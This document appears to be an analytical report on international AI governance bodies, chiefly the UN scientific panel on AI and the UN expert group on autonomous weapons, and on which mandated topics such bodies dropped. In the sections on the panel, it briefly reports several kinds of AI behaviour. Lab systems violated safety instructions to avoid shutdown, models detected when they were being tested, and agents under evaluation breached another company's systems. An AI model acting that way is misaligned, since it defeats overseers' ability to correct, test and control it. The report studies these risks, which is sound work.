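The body recommended a data framework with common rules on where AI training data comes from and how developers may use it, and trusts through which people could share their data on agreed terms. In the Compact's section on AI, governments encouraged access to open training data and promised to cooperate on representative datasets, but did not set up the framework. The Compact covers data governance in a separate section, so uptake of this recommendation remains uncoded.

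**The AI office.** Governments asked for a proposal to turn the technology envoy's office into one that would coordinate digital work across the UN. This led to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, whose tasks include leading the UN's work on the financing commitment. It gives the UN the coordinating staff that the body had wanted, but they also have to cover the rest of digital policy.

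The Compact's AI commitments do not create an agency or an international system of monitoring or enforcement. Governments promised to promote transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI, but left each country to decide how. They will review the Compact at a high-level meeting during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. That meeting is their next scheduled opportunity to take up monitoring and enforcement.

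## The UN scientific panel on AI

The UN now has a standing scientific panel on AI, which was the advisory body's first recommendation. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence about AI. The Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days where governments, companies and other groups discuss policy. The Secretary-General alone had written the advisory body's terms, but member states negotiated the panel's mandate and put firm limits on it.

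### The resolution clause by clause

The table sets the clauses on the panel in the United Nations resolution beside the panel's record up to early December 2026.

| Clause | What it provides | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | The panel and the Dialogue deal only with non-military AI | The panel left out military AI |
| 1 | 40 members, serving in a personal capacity for three years | Terms run from February 2026 to February 2029 |
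| 1(a) | One annual summary report, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", with thematic briefs if the panel wants them | Preliminary report in July 2026; first brief in September |
| 1(b) | Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country | Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines |
| 1(c) | Working groups and informal consultation of outside experts, as needed | Seven working groups |
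| 1(d) | Updates to the General Assembly up to twice a year | One on 19 June 2026 |
| 1(e) | Presentation of the annual report at the Dialogue | Preliminary report presented in Geneva in July 2026 |
| 2 | Full disclosure of conflicts of interest, at nomination and afterwards | Members make disclosures; the clause does not require publication |
| 3 | An open call; no more than two members of one nationality or affiliation; no UN staff | 37 nationalities |
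| 10 and 11 | Staff support within existing resources; voluntary contributions, which donors must make public | A secretariat drawn from several UN bodies |
| 12 | The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact | Due in the session that opens in September 2027 |

The panel is required to produce only a yearly report. Briefs are optional, and so are updates, because "up to twice a year" sets a maximum but no minimum.

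The panel has a permanent duty to report, but the clause on resources gives it no budget of its own. In June, Bengio, the AI researcher who had also advised the American committee, told the General Assembly that a retreat in Madrid in April had been crucial to finishing the report. Bengio then asked governments to keep paying for such meetings, according to the automatic transcript of the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

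### The appointment vote

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and in February 2026 the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. China, Germany and the United States each have two members, the most the resolution allows. Mark Coeckelbergh, one of the ethicists from the EU's expert group, is also on the panel.

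The United States voted against the panel in February, although it had let the Assembly adopt the resolution on the panel and the Dialogue by consensus the previous August. Its delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. This is a weak objection to the panel, which cannot make or recommend rules. It is a stronger objection to the Dialogue, because the resolution tells the co-chairs of the Dialogue's second session to seek agreement among governments on priorities for governing AI.

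### Does a preliminary report count as the annual one?

The members' terms began on 12 February, according to Minkara (2026) of the UN's information centre in Washington. They first met on 3 March and published their report on 1 July, just under 20 weeks after their terms began. According to a UN transcript, Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, told reporters at the launch that they had written the report in about a month and a half.

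The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI called its report preliminary. In a press release that day, the panel (2026) promised its "first comprehensive report in 2027", and Bengio had told the General Assembly that the first annual report would come that year. On this account, the panel has not yet delivered an annual report, the only thing its mandate requires.

Other sources described the July report as the annual one. The UN's FAQ had announced an "inaugural annual report" for Geneva, and the meeting's programme, reproduced in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), lists a presentation of "the annual report". *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) also called it the panel's first annual report.

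The wording of the resolution favours counting the July report as an annual report. Member states asked for a "summary report" that analyses existing research, and set no minimum scope. The panel produced a 46-page report of this kind, drawing on more than 380 references, and presented it at the Dialogue as clause 1(e) requires. The American defence commission's initial report, by comparison, had four pages that mostly described its plans. If the July report did not count, the panel would also go almost 15 months without an annual report, since the second Dialogue is in May 2027. The July report therefore counts here as delivered and on time, although the panel's own label for it is a reason to hold the 2027 report to a higher standard.

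The panel's speed led to a minor inconsistency in its report. In the executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the economics chapter, the figure is roughly 60 per cent, the baseline is 1940, and the claim covers only the United States. An outside reviewer would probably have caught this, but the resolution doesn't require outside review. In June, Bengio said the panel might later set up consultation with outside experts.

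The panels on climate and biodiversity have much longer assessment cycles, at six to seven years for climate and three years for biodiversity, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. This leaves time for extensive review of drafts. AI moves too fast for that. The scientific panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows to between three and eight times its starting length in the year between annual reports. Even a report published on time will be partly out of date for most of the time until the next one, so the optional briefs are more important than their place in the resolution suggests.

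### Opportunities, risks and impacts

The resolution names three things for the panel to assess, so the mandate has three items.

| Mandate item | Examples from the preliminary report | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | Screening for eye disease, forecasts of food shortages, AI tutors | Answered |
| Risks | Cyberattacks, manipulation, AI agents that break safety instructions | Answered |
| Impacts | Early effects on jobs, mental health, children and the environment | Answered, narrowly |

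The panel covered 100 per cent of the items, or 67 per cent if the narrow answer counts only as a mention. The items are so broad that almost any general report on AI would score well, so how the panel handled them is more informative than the score.

When discussing opportunities, the panel generally stated the conditions under which a benefit appears. One example is a field experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better during practice than students without AI, and those with a tutor designed to give hints did 127 per cent better. But the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed in a later assessment, a harm that the hint-giving tutor reduced. This finding can help a minister decide whether to buy AI for schools, because it distinguishes the effect of the product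 from the effect of how teachers and designers set it up.

The panel was firmest on risks. It reported that AI systems in the laboratory had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, that some models can detect when they are being tested, and that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It also said that outsiders find these risks hard to check because companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share.

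Impacts are harder to assess because they take time to appear and to measure. The panel cited American data showing that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, and Danish data showing almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It took the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but age could explain part of the difference, because the American figure covers only young workers.

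The panel also listed seven areas in which it could not yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on single tasks add up to gains for a whole economy;
- the effect on jobs;
- how far AI helps non-state actors to misuse chemical and biological technologies;
- the use of energy, water and minerals;
- the global supply chain behind AI;
- whether existing governance measures work;
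- the effects on individuals and society over time.

The code is narrow mainly because five of the seven are impacts (all except the third and sixth). Admitting a gap can still count as an answer, since the panel's task was to synthesise existing research, which sometimes settles nothing. On productivity, for example, the panel set out forecasts ranging from a gain of under 1 per cent over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation, and attributed the spread to different assumptions about adoption and new kinds of work. On the supply chain, it wrote little more than that someone should investigate further. If the supply chain were a separate mandate item, it would be coded as passed on.

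In June, India asked the panel to give opportunities and risks equal attention. The preliminary report does not do so, judging by a rough page count. Of the 18 pages of findings by domain, the chapter on uses in science, health, education and agriculture has two, while the chapters on security and the environment, human rights, and child safety together have about eight. This is a matter of emphasis rather than an omission, because other chapters also discuss benefits and the resolution lists opportunities and risks without asking for equal coverage.

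### Military AI and part of the biological risk

The military exclusion appears only in the resolution's preamble, which gives background, not in its numbered paragraphs. The panel still quoted the wording as an explicit limit, although a bolder panel might have argued that a preamble is not binding. It left out military applications and autonomous weapons, which a separate expert group under a UN weapons convention discusses. Because member states set this limit, the topic counts as excluded.

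The exclusion is harder to apply to technologies with both military and civilian uses. The panel decided that the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies falls outside its mandate "to the extent that they concern military domain". It kept misuse by non-state actors within its scope and listed it as one of the seven evidence gaps. The panel wrote that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous biological agents, but the extent of the danger is poorly understood.

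This division follows the resolution but fits the science badly. A model that can help a terrorist design a pathogen can also help a state laboratory, and researchers would measure the ability with much the same tests. The report covers only the first kind of user. The panel drew no such line for cyberattacks. It gave two pages to the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find flaws in widely used software, though armed forces exploit such flaws too. The panel probably treated cyberattacks differently because companies had published detailed results on cyber capabilities in April 2026, and because defending civilian systems is plainly non-military.

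Governments did not keep entirely to the boundary either. Tanner and colleagues report that Guterres renewed a call for controls on autonomous weapons at the opening of the Geneva Dialogue.

### How far the panel kept from prescribing policy

The panel's audience disagrees more about what the rule against prescription means than about any other part of the mandate. At the June briefing, the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". Later in the meeting, India endorsed the group's statement but also warned the panel against policy prescription.

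Bengio answered that the panel makes no recommendations because governments would then politicise its work. At the launch he argued that facts and preferences are different kinds of thing, and that mixing them distorts the facts. Ressa added that the report is usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it leaves out prescriptions. A reporter from the news agency AFP objected that the climate panel had spent decades describing a problem without getting governments to solve it. Bengio replied that the Dialogue exists to discuss policy and that scientists remain free to campaign outside the panel.

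The passage about the UN itself tests the rule most directly. The panel wrote that AI developers, governments and scientists need a lasting forum for structured dialogue, and called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for hosting one. This stays just within the rule, because the panel named existing venues, presented the UN as a complement to them and did not tell anyone what to do. But the panel cited no evidence for its judgement that the option is "promising", and a UN body should be especially careful when it praises the UN as a solution.

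Other sentences come closer to recommending policy. The panel wrote that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", that AI agents are a change that "demands action", and that the most urgent shift in governance is from moderating content to regulating the design of the systems that spread it. The first is effectively a policy recommendation. It doesn't specify a law or a legislature, which is probably why 40 members who had agreed not to make recommendations accepted it.

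The panel could help governments choose policies, without prescribing any, by comparing what different policies achieve. It counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to codes of ethics, and found that few come with any measure of real-world effect. It has promised a brief on the subject, which could include this comparison.

The Manushya Foundation, a human rights organisation, complained that the panel describes harms in detail "yet refuses to name who profits", and that it retreats into remedies such as literacy campaigns and impact assessments. The first complaint is overstated, because the panel named ASML, TSMC and NVIDIA as firms that dominate steps in the supply chain and charted the revenues of AI companies. The second is fairer, and it suggests that a panel can favour certain policies through the remedies it lists. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific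 Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to how the panel treats human agency, but thought it sensible to trace harm to design and deployment decisions, as the panel does in one passage.

### Independence from governments and companies

Governments had already fought over the panel's independence while negotiating the resolution. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in those talks, recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations article that the bloc wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Under the adopted text, states can nominate candidates, but the Secretary-General proposes the list and UN officials do not review the findings.

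The panel's ties to industry remain the harder problem. The European Union pointed out in June that many members have affiliations with technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes, and asked how the panel manages conflicts. Ressa listed three safeguards: continuing disclosure, confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who can enter meetings or see documents. Bengio described another, which no member used. Before publication, each member could register a disagreement that would appear in the report, but no member could veto the text.

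A week after the panel published its preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report leaves open how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. Virginia Dignum does not oppose the idea of the panel, having served on the advisory body that proposed it. The resolution supports part of the complaint, because it requires donors' contributions to be public but does not require the same for members' conflicts of interest. Confidential meetings protect members from pressure but also prevent outsiders from checking whether the protection works. Publishing members' conflict-of-interest disclosures would be easy and would address much of this.

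### The Geneva Dialogue and the months since

More than 3,000 people took part in the first Dialogue in Geneva, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States had voted against the panel but sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

The resolution lists seven topics for the Dialogue after the word "including". Six are recognisable in the titles of the Geneva sessions: safety, capacity, the wider implications of AI, compatible rules, human rights, and transparency and oversight. No session title mentions the seventh, open-source software and open models. Participants may well have raised it in sessions on other topics, so this report leaves it uncoded.

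It is too early to measure uptake, but one possible sign is the summary that the Dialogue's co-chairs published in September. They stressed, as the panel had, that the AI divide is mainly about a country's capacity to shape the technology and less about access to it. The panel may have influenced them, but Tanner and colleagues report that governments had already ranked capacity-building first in consultations that began six months before Geneva, while most other groups put safety first. Governments were therefore likely to stress capacity whatever the panel wrote.

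The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued its first thematic brief on 21 September, as an advance unedited version. Its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), described how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and concluded that stopping them did not guarantee control over more capable agents. In July the panel had named the environment, child safety and governance instruments as likely subjects for briefs. It wrote first about an incident from that summer, a sensible use of the clause that lets it choose its own topics.

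The next Dialogue is on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, under co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The co-chairs have to find "common understandings on priority areas" among governments that still disagree about the scope and institutions of AI governance. The panel has ten months after its preliminary report to write the full report for that meeting, and its members serve until February 2029. The resolution provides for a Dialogue every year, alternating between Geneva and New York, but it names host conferences only for 2026 and 2027.

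### The International AI Safety Report

Another international group reviewed the science before the panel did. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, governments backed a report on the safety of advanced AI, chaired by Bengio. The UK's science department, DSIT (2024), published an interim edition on 17 May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before an international AI summit.

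| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A summit of invited governments | A General Assembly resolution |
| Subject | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage the risks | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI |
| First product | Interim edition, about six months after the summit | Preliminary report, under 20 weeks after terms began |
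| First full edition | January 2025 | Due in 2027 |

The earlier project was easier to finish because its subject was narrower. It did not have to cover crop forecasts, school tutoring or the survival of small languages. It also began with an interim edition, as the UN panel did with its preliminary report.

The two overlap considerably. The panel cited the 2026 Safety Report at least seven times, including for its central idea, the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who wait for firm evidence may get it too late to act on it. On the risks of advanced AI, the panel was therefore partly summarising an existing summary, produced under the same chair. It contributed more of its own on benefits, languages and unequal capacity. These subjects matter most to developing countries, which the Bletchley process had represented less well.

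More than 30 countries and international organisations backed the 2026 Safety Report. The United States supported the previous edition but not this one. Both assessments therefore lack US endorsement. By the panel's figures, the United States hosts 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters.

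## The UN expert group on autonomous weapons

Governments excluded military AI from the UN scientific panel's scope, but they had already set up a separate group for one military use of AI. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Autonomous weapons are the group's only subject, so its record is a good test of whether a dedicated body produces an answer on a difficult topic.

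The "experts" are diplomats, military lawyers and technical advisers who speak for their governments. Any member state can take part, and the group decides by consensus, so one delegation can block a sentence, a report or even the agenda. The UN's advisory body on AI, by contrast, could publish a report that most of its members supported.

The group also consists largely of the governments that commissioned it. The treaty's member states write the mandate, send delegates to carry it out and decide what to do with the result. A government that dislikes the direction of the work can therefore try to stop it at any of these three stages.

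### Ten years of mandates

The member states held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then created the group at a review conference, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They have kept renewing its mandate, each time asking for something slightly more definite.

| Period | What the states asked for | What the group produced |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | Possible recommendations on ways to deal with the technology | Eleven guiding principles |
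| 2020–2021 | Work on a framework of rules and practices, with recommendations for the 2021 review conference | No agreed recommendations on substance |
| 2022 | Possible measures, agreed by consensus | A short report, mostly restating existing law |
| 2023 | More intensive work on the same task | A report stating that forces must not use weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war |
| 2024–2026 | Elements of an instrument | A consensus report with a definition and a set of elements |
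| 2027–2028 | An instrument | Not yet due |

The 2019 principles state that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are not binding and do not define these weapons.

The consensus rule has also delayed the group's work. Two mandates later, the group opened its session on 7 March, switched to informal meetings on 9 March and did not adopt an agenda until 25 July, according to the official record (United Nations, 2022).

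### The mandate of November 2023

The wording that the states agreed in 2023 appears in the final report of their 2025 meeting:

- The group was to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument".
- It had to do this "without prejudging its nature", so it could not settle whether the instrument would be a binding treaty.
- It was also to formulate "other possible measures" to address the technology.
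- It had to report to the next review conference, in November 2026, and was to finish "as soon as possible preferably before the end of 2025".

The group met for ten days a year. From late 2024 it worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks.

The group could perhaps have finished by the preferred date. Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament organisation, reported that in September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. They also thought the text was already good enough to fulfil the mandate. Other states disagreed, and the treaty's annual meeting that November did not speed up the work. According to Reaching Critical Will, the states had trouble finding anyone to chair the meeting, cut it from three days to one, and finished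 in 31 minutes.

The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, eight months after the preferred date and ten weeks before the review conference. The report counts as on time because the word "preferably" made the earlier date a preference, and the conference was the firm deadline.

### What the group delivered

In den Bosch presented the report to the states a few days later, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed elements include a definition of the weapons, a statement that humanitarian law applies to them, and a requirement for control and human judgement. They also cover ways to reduce risks throughout a system's life and responsibility for what the system does.

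| Mandate item | Main response | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Elements of an instrument | An agreed set, from the definition to accountability | Answered |
| Other possible measures | Steps to reduce risk, presented together with the elements | Answered, narrowly |
| Legal nature of the instrument | Left open, as the mandate required | Excluded |

Coverage of the mandate's two items is 100 per cent, or 50 per cent if the narrow answer counts only as a mention. With so few items, the percentage means little. The mandate did not list the definition, human control or prohibitions as separate tasks, so the group could deliver "a set of elements" whatever it included or left out. The mandate also did not cover whether the rules should be binding, the question that divides governments most.

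The definition is still an achievement, since one had, in the US delegation's words, "long eluded us". Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### The last day of talks

Much of what the report lacks disappeared at the very end. The Washington Post reported that US and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed on the final day, citing three people familiar with the talks and documents it had seen. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, summarises the Post's findings. The deleted clauses would have required:

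- weapons that operate predictably and reliably;
- attention to ethics when forces use them;
- human review of targets chosen by AI before an attack.

The changes came in a closed meeting, without UN cameras or civil society observers. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

Xinhua is the state news agency of a rival power, but its account closely matches another summary of the same article, IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Austria had also complained openly before the Post's article appeared. It told the other states that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

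The states recorded at the top of their draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A clause that every delegation had provisionally accepted could therefore still be deleted on the last evening, when the alternative was to have no report at all. The rule is common in diplomacy and helps states trade concessions, but here it gave the most power to the delegations that minded least if the talks failed.

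The US position is odd because a 2023 Pentagon directive contains provisions similar to some of the deleted ones. According to Tan, President Trump ordered an update to that directive in June 2026, but the government had not published it by late September. American diplomats may have wanted to avoid an international text stricter than the updated directive.

### Four points still in dispute

The group defined a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing death, without an operator's intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained on the last day that the test is what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose. If soldiers send a weapon against a particular enemy formation, they have chosen the target themselves. If they give the weapon only a category of target and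 it decides which objects to attack, the definition covers it.

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari's analysis for EJIL: Talk!, finds a problem with a late change of wording. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", while the final text requires only that they operate together. In den Bosch thought the meaning was the same, but Sari doubts this because almost any sensor in a modern military network might supply the data for an attack. Under the final wording, a state might have to give ordinary sensors the legal review that a protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons.

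The states agreed that human judgement and control are necessary for complying with the law, but they did not agree on how much control is needed or at what stage. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods. Türkiye stated for the record that the text does not require constant, direct control of a weapon. Panama regretted that the text no longer included practical guidance on applying control. Without such guidance, two armies could follow very different practices and both claim to comply.

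**Prohibitions.** France sees the report as confirming a two-part approach, in which states ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Austria wants a protocol that makes that distinction. Russia sees no convincing case for any new restriction and argues that the weapons could reduce harm to civilians. India warned against stigmatising new technology. Türkiye declared that "must" in the report refers only to duties a state already has, which would mean that the report prohibits nothing new.

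**Legal form.** The states' preferences for the next mandate, as they described them in early September, were spread widely:

| Preferred next step | States |
|---|---|
| Negotiate a binding protocol | Austria, Panama, Switzerland |
| Negotiate, without specifying the legal form | South Africa |
| Negotiate if others will accept it | France |
| Any mandate within the treaty that all can accept | China, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom |
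| More expert discussion | India, Russia, United States |
| No step towards a binding instrument | Türkiye |

Support for negotiations had grown since Brazil's statement. In *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 states that accepted the elements as a basis for negotiations.

### The review conference of November 2026

The group recommended that the states at the review conference endorse the elements and decide, by consensus, how the work should continue. The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda that day.

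Løvold's account of the drafting, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), reports that a majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening, all the proposal's main terms were in square brackets, which mark text that is not agreed. Over the next day and night, the "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

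At about two on Saturday morning, the draft called for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

The group now has 2027 and 2028 to write an instrument, and the states will decide afterwards whether it is legally binding (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) also reported that the rules could be legally binding or optional.

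Løvold, who plainly favours a treaty, calls the new process non-committal. That is a fair description of its legal force, but the task has grown from listing the elements of an instrument to writing one. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The ICRC and the UN Secretary-General had wanted states to finish a treaty by 2026, so the talks are already late by their timetable.

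### Consensus, and the General Assembly as an alternative

Critics blame the consensus rule for this result. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, reported that 98 states supported a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, though Jurist's description of the group includes states that are merely open to negotiating one. Even so, a large group of governments wanted to go further than the outcome allows, and a small number prevented it and will be able to do so again in 2028.

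The UN General Assembly, by contrast, can decide by majority. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A year later it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to call for consultations, which took place in New York in May 2025. States outside the weapons treaty could take part, and the talks could cover human rights and policing as well as war. But the Assembly's resolutions are not binding, and it has not opened treaty negotiations.

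Many governments want to keep the talks in Geneva anyway. Japan and South Korea stressed that the major military powers take part there. Russia called discussion elsewhere counterproductive, and India warned against parallel sets of rules. Russia and India have an obvious interest in keeping the talks there because each holds a veto. South Africa's support is stronger evidence of the forum's appeal, because it wanted a mandate to negotiate and still cautioned against moving the talks outside the treaty.

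They argue that rules on autonomous weapons achieve little if the states most likely to build them stay out. The US defence commission had used a similar argument against a ban, since it expected Russia and China to break their promises. Their argument is weaker when the alternative is a text that binds nobody. So far, the Geneva process has secured a public statement by the United States, Russia and China that these weapons require human judgement and control. The statement has some value, but it leaves each of them free to decide what that requirement means.

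Landmines are the best precedent, and they support both sides. In 1996, states meeting under the same weapons treaty agreed only to limit the use of anti-personnel mines. Canada and others then negotiated a full ban outside it, and more than 160 states joined. The United States, Russia and China did not, yet the trade in these mines largely collapsed. But Russia's absence eventually weakened its neighbours' commitment, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the ban because of the Russian threat.

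Panama has suggested a route that would not require leaving the weapons treaty. Under Article 8, a majority of members can call a conference to consider a new protocol. A single state would then be unable to block the talks, although the conference might still need consensus to adopt anything.

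## Which mandated topics were dropped

Nine of the eleven bodies had mandates that can be coded item by item. The exceptions are the German study commission, whose title sets only broad aims, and the Australian expert group, which published no report of its own. The nine mandates contain 72 items, including the four topics that Congress gave to the law-enforcement subcommittee of the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC). The bodies answered 64 items (89 per cent), and NAIAC dropped four. The other four, three for Sweden and one for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), are uncoded.

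That total is generous, because 14 of the 64 answers are narrow. Counting those as mere mentions would lower it to 50 out of 72, or 69 per cent. A total could also hide a topic that several bodies avoided, so the evidence has to be sorted by topic.

### Nine topics across nine bodies

The table below tests nine topics that critics of these bodies have raised or that a sponsor might prefer to leave alone. Choosing topics already under suspicion should make omissions easier to find. Three rules govern the codes:

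- A topic counts only for bodies whose mandate named it.
- If the topic is one part of a compound item, the code covers that part alone. NAIAC's item on the state of the science counted as answered, for example, but its work on progress toward general AI counts here as a mention.
- If a mandate split the topic into several items, the body gets credit for answering at least half of them.

The codes are A for answered, A* for answered narrowly, M for mentioned, D for mostly dropped and X for excluded by the mandate. A plus sign means nobody asked for the topic but the body covered it anyway, even if only in a sentence or two. A dash means the mandate did not name the topic and the evidence gathered here includes no work on it. A question mark means the topic is uncoded.

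| Topic | NSCAI | NAIAC | EU group | Sweden | Canada | GPAI | UN advisory body | UN science panel | UN weapons group | Answered / named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | A | + | + | – | – | X | + | X | A | 2 of 2 |
| Outright prohibitions | + | + | + | – | – | X | + | X | ? | None named |
| General AI and loss of control | – | M | + | – | – | – | + | + | – | 0 of 1 |
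| Review of the sponsor's own programme | + | D | – | + | – | – | – | – | – | 0 of 1 |
| Police use and facial recognition | – | A* | + | – | – | – | – | – | – | 1 of 1 |
| Job displacement and the future of work | – | A | A* | – | – | A | – | + | – | 3 of 3 |
| Environmental cost of AI | – | – | + | – | – | + | – | + | – | None named |
| Enforcement and oversight | A | A | – | – | + | X | + | X | – | 2 of 2 |
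| Funding and investment | A | A* | + | A | + | – | + | – | – | 3 of 3 |

Sponsors named one of these topics in only 13 of the 81 cells. The bodies answered in 11 of those 13 (85 per cent), and NAIAC was responsible for both failures.

### Topics that sponsors rarely or never requested

Only two of the nine bodies gave a full answer on military AI, but they were also the only two asked about it, so the low count does not suggest avoidance. Congress asked the US defence commission (NSCAI) about military risks, and the members of the weapons treaty asked their expert group about autonomous weapons. Governments excluded the subject from the mandates of GPAI and the UN scientific panel, and the other five sponsors did not name it. One of those five, the Swedish government, did ask about AI and security, which is broader than military use. Counting that request would change the result from two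 out of two to three out of three.

No sponsor asked for a list of forbidden uses. The EU group's abandoned red lines were its own idea (see the section on that group). GPAI's terms steered its experts away from high-level norms and policy, and the UN panel may not prescribe policy, so both are marked X for prohibitions and enforcement. The weapons group probably won't be required to propose prohibitions in its next round either, because diplomats removed that word from its new mandate in November 2026.

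Topics that a request only implies should not be coded as mandated. If they were, almost anything could become an unmet duty, and critics could choose the duty after reading the report. For example, a sponsor who asks for ethics guidelines on fundamental rights presumably wants to know what nobody should ever do to people. It is reasonable to expect a good report to cover such bans, but omitting them does not count as dropping a mandated topic if the request only implied them.

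None of the nine mandates covered the environmental harm AI causes. The German commission's title did include "ecological potential", but that phrase suggests benefits more than the electricity and water that data centres use.

### The two topics that NAIAC dropped

Congress was the only sponsor to ask about progress toward general AI, and NAIAC never assessed it. The members probably did not overlook the request. On 18 October 2023 an advocacy group reminded them that the topic was in both their statute and their charter, according to the Center for AI Policy's *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023). More than a year later, on 28 January 2025, the committee approved its draft advice to the Trump administration, and general AI was not among the ten priority issues that MeriTalk listed.

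Congress also gave NAIAC five duties to review the government's own AI programme, and the committee answered only two. Because each of these topics was in only one mandate, we cannot tell from this evidence whether the problem was the topic or the committee. Advisers may generally avoid judging their sponsor's programme, or NAIAC may have had too many duties. A second body with the same task would help to distinguish these explanations, but there was none among the nine.

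### Topics that the bodies answered

Jobs are the best-covered social topic. In its 2023 findings on future risks, NAIAC pointed out that studies of jobs "exposed" to AI do not measure job losses, since a market can expand as tasks are automated. It still warned that inequality could rise sharply alongside productivity unless the government tracked labour market changes and prepared help such as retraining or wage insurance. NIST (2025) also lists October 2024 proceedings on "just transitions" for workers among the committee's work.

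However, the score of three out of three is less impressive than it looks, because only NAIAC's mandate named displacement. The EU group and GPAI had to cover the "future of work", which a body can do without saying much about people who lose their jobs. The clearest omission on this subject came from the German commission, which is not in the table and left the future of social security to another body.

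The result on police use depends on how much weight facial recognition is given. NAIAC's subcommittee set out a taxonomy of police uses of AI in the *Year 1 Report & Roadmap* (2024). Its recommendations addressed three of its four topics but not the question of special limits on facial recognition. If that question had its own row, it would be coded M and score zero out of one.

Funding was an easy topic because sponsors asked the bodies how to increase investment, and experts who work on AI seldom object to more money for it. NAIAC's code is narrow because it reported unfilled budgets and asked for more funds but did not really compare American investment with other countries', as its statute required.

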